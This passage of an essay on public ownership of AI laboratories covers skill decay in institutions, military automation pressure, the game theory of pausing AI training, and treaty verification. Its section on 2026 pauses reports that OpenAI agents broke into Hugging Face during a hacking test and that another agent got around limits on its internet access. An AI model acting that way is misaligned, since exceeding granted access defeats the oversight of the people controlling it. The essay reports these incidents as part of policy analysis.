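where *D* is the share of decisions that the institution delegates, and *U* is 1 if its people's skills go unused and 0 if they don't. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. In a second equation, delegation rises as capacity falls, and also when media systems amplify whatever is causing the most outrage, because institutions then put their resources into visible crises.

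With those numbers, Sahoo estimates that capacity falls below the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as registers for contesting decisions delay this by some years but do not prevent it. Varying the rate of decay gives a range of eight to 50 years. The endpoint is always the same, which Sahoo finds reassuring, but the formula guarantees this. The bracket can never be greater than 1, and the formula has no term for hiring or training anyone, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise.

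Adding one changes the result. The last column below assumes the agency rebuilds 3% of its original capacity each year and holds delegation steady.

| What the agency does | Yearly loss of capacity | Years until half is left, without rebuilding | Where capacity settles, with rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates half its decisions, staff keep practising | 4% | 17 | 75% |
| Delegates everything, staff keep practising | 8% | 8.3 | 38% |
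| Delegates everything, nobody practises | 17% | 3.7 | 18% |

The rates of decay are also poorly supported. Sahoo supports the claim that people lose 10–20% of complex cognitive skills a month without practice by citing an article entitled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. A case study of the US budget puts spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion, or about 86% of all federal spending. Federal spending that year was about $2.7 trillion, so the share would have been closer to 5%. The model is best read as a precise statement of a worry, and its dates should not be relied on.

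The evidence is better for the first step, in which people lose ability when AI does their work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues. In one, people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant until the researchers took it away without warning. These people then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. They also gave up more often, so part of the gap may reflect lost patience rather than lost skill. The trials cannot show what happens to a ministry over ten years.

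Even a real loss of skill need not be permanent. Dahl separated delegation from alienation, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly calls disempowerment permanent only when people have no realistic means of regaining their influence. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) lists what keeps citizens able to criticise and replace their representatives, including journalism, courts, opposition parties and education. An agency whose staff had lost their skills could recover with help from such institutions, provided the institutions had not come to rely on the same AI.

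Public ownership may help most with the rebuilding. Sahoo proposes budgets for long-term work that only a supermajority can change, and a rule that people must deliberate on the most important decisions even when this is slower. The first proposal resembles a soft budget constraint that a legislature creates deliberately and limits to one use. A private company could hardly promise its investors that it would stay inefficient indefinitely, although a regulator could require it to keep trained staff. The legislature would have to protect this money from the next savings target.

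### Rivalry between states

Almost all armies are publicly owned and have no shareholders, yet they may face the strongest pressure to automate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that AI systems should replace human operators because they are faster and may be cheaper. An officer who insists on human judgement may lose to an enemy who does not. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to the economy and diplomacy, where countries that rely on people may fall behind countries that give AI more power.

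The paper on arms control suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. A country can have good reason to do this. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction. Americans had at least as much reason as Russians to want a person making that judgment.

Rivalry is also one reason governments want to own AI companies. Kalash describes a possible Indian stake in the developer Sarvam AI, Gulf states' investments and European plans for large computing centres, and concludes that no serious state wants to depend entirely on private or foreign AI. A government that bought a laboratory to avoid falling behind would be reluctant to agree to a delay.

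### Would a state owner have paused?

Private laboratories paused some training in 2026. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped more training after an agent got around limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

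So competition did not make pausing impossible, but these pauses were partial and followed incidents that the companies' own systems had caused. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slower pace. He proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. On its own, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, because the other steps depended on others.

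Governments were more reluctant to slow down. In September President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and an accord he signed with six technology companies was voluntary. After his summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither limits training. The American government had used export controls to stop a single model in June, so it was willing to act on a particular danger even though it opposed a general slowdown.

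A state owner could have paid for idle computers and staff more easily than OpenAI could, but it is less clear whether it would have wanted to. NASA, the American space agency, planned to reach 24 space shuttle flights a year, and the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 found that pressure to meet this schedule had contributed to the accident. Public ownership had not made NASA cautious, but it helped the agency afford to stop shuttle flights for the next 32 months, a delay that might have bankrupted a private launch company.

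Suppose a country gains 10 if it and its rival both pause, loses 30 if it pauses alone, and gets nothing if it keeps going. Pausing is worthwhile only if the country thinks there is more than a 75% chance that its rival will pause too. If it fears for its security and puts the loss from pausing alone at 90, that chance must be more than 90%. A company that would lose only some customers might put the loss at 10, in which case it would need a chance of just more than 50%.

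However, a government should also value safety more than a company does, because its citizens would suffer most of the harm from an accident. If the gain from a joint pause is 30 and the loss from pausing alone is 90, the figure is back at 75%. Pausing would therefore be harder for a state owner than for a company if its fear of falling behind grows more than its concern about accidents, and easier if it grows less. The statements of September 2026 suggest the American government was more afraid of falling behind.

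### What governments can do that firms cannot

Supporters of public ownership can reply that governments can reduce the pressure to automate in ways that companies cannot. A company that agrees with its rivals to slow down may break competition law, and it cannot punish a rival that cheats. A legislature can order every laboratory in the country to stop, and governments can sign treaties with one another.

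A country could pause AI development at home without owning the laboratories, because a law could bind private ones. Public ownership might make such a law easier to enforce, because the owner's directors would see the training plans. Sanders's bill would reduce this advantage, because it forbids the commission to coordinate how rival companies compete.

Nuclear testing shows that a lasting pause between countries depends on each being able to check that the others comply. The governments of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all controlled their weapons programmes, and they stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions. They left out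 underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. France and China did not join, and both later tested in the atmosphere.

An agreement to pause AI training would need the same things. Every country able to train the most advanced models would have to join, or the others would have to be able to deny it the chips. Each would need a way to detect large training runs, perhaps through data centre inspections and chip sales records, and all would have to agree on what counts as a violation. If a country could gain more by racing ahead of a paused rival than by pausing together, the agreement would need penalties as well as trust.

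Governments would also have to control their own laboratories, including secret military ones. A state that owned its laboratories could give them orders more easily, but its rivals might find it harder to believe that the laboratories had obeyed. Inspectors can ask a private company for its records and compare them with what its suppliers, investors and former employees report. To convince its rivals, a government that owns the laboratory and the data centre, and can classify the records of both, would have to let foreign inspectors in.
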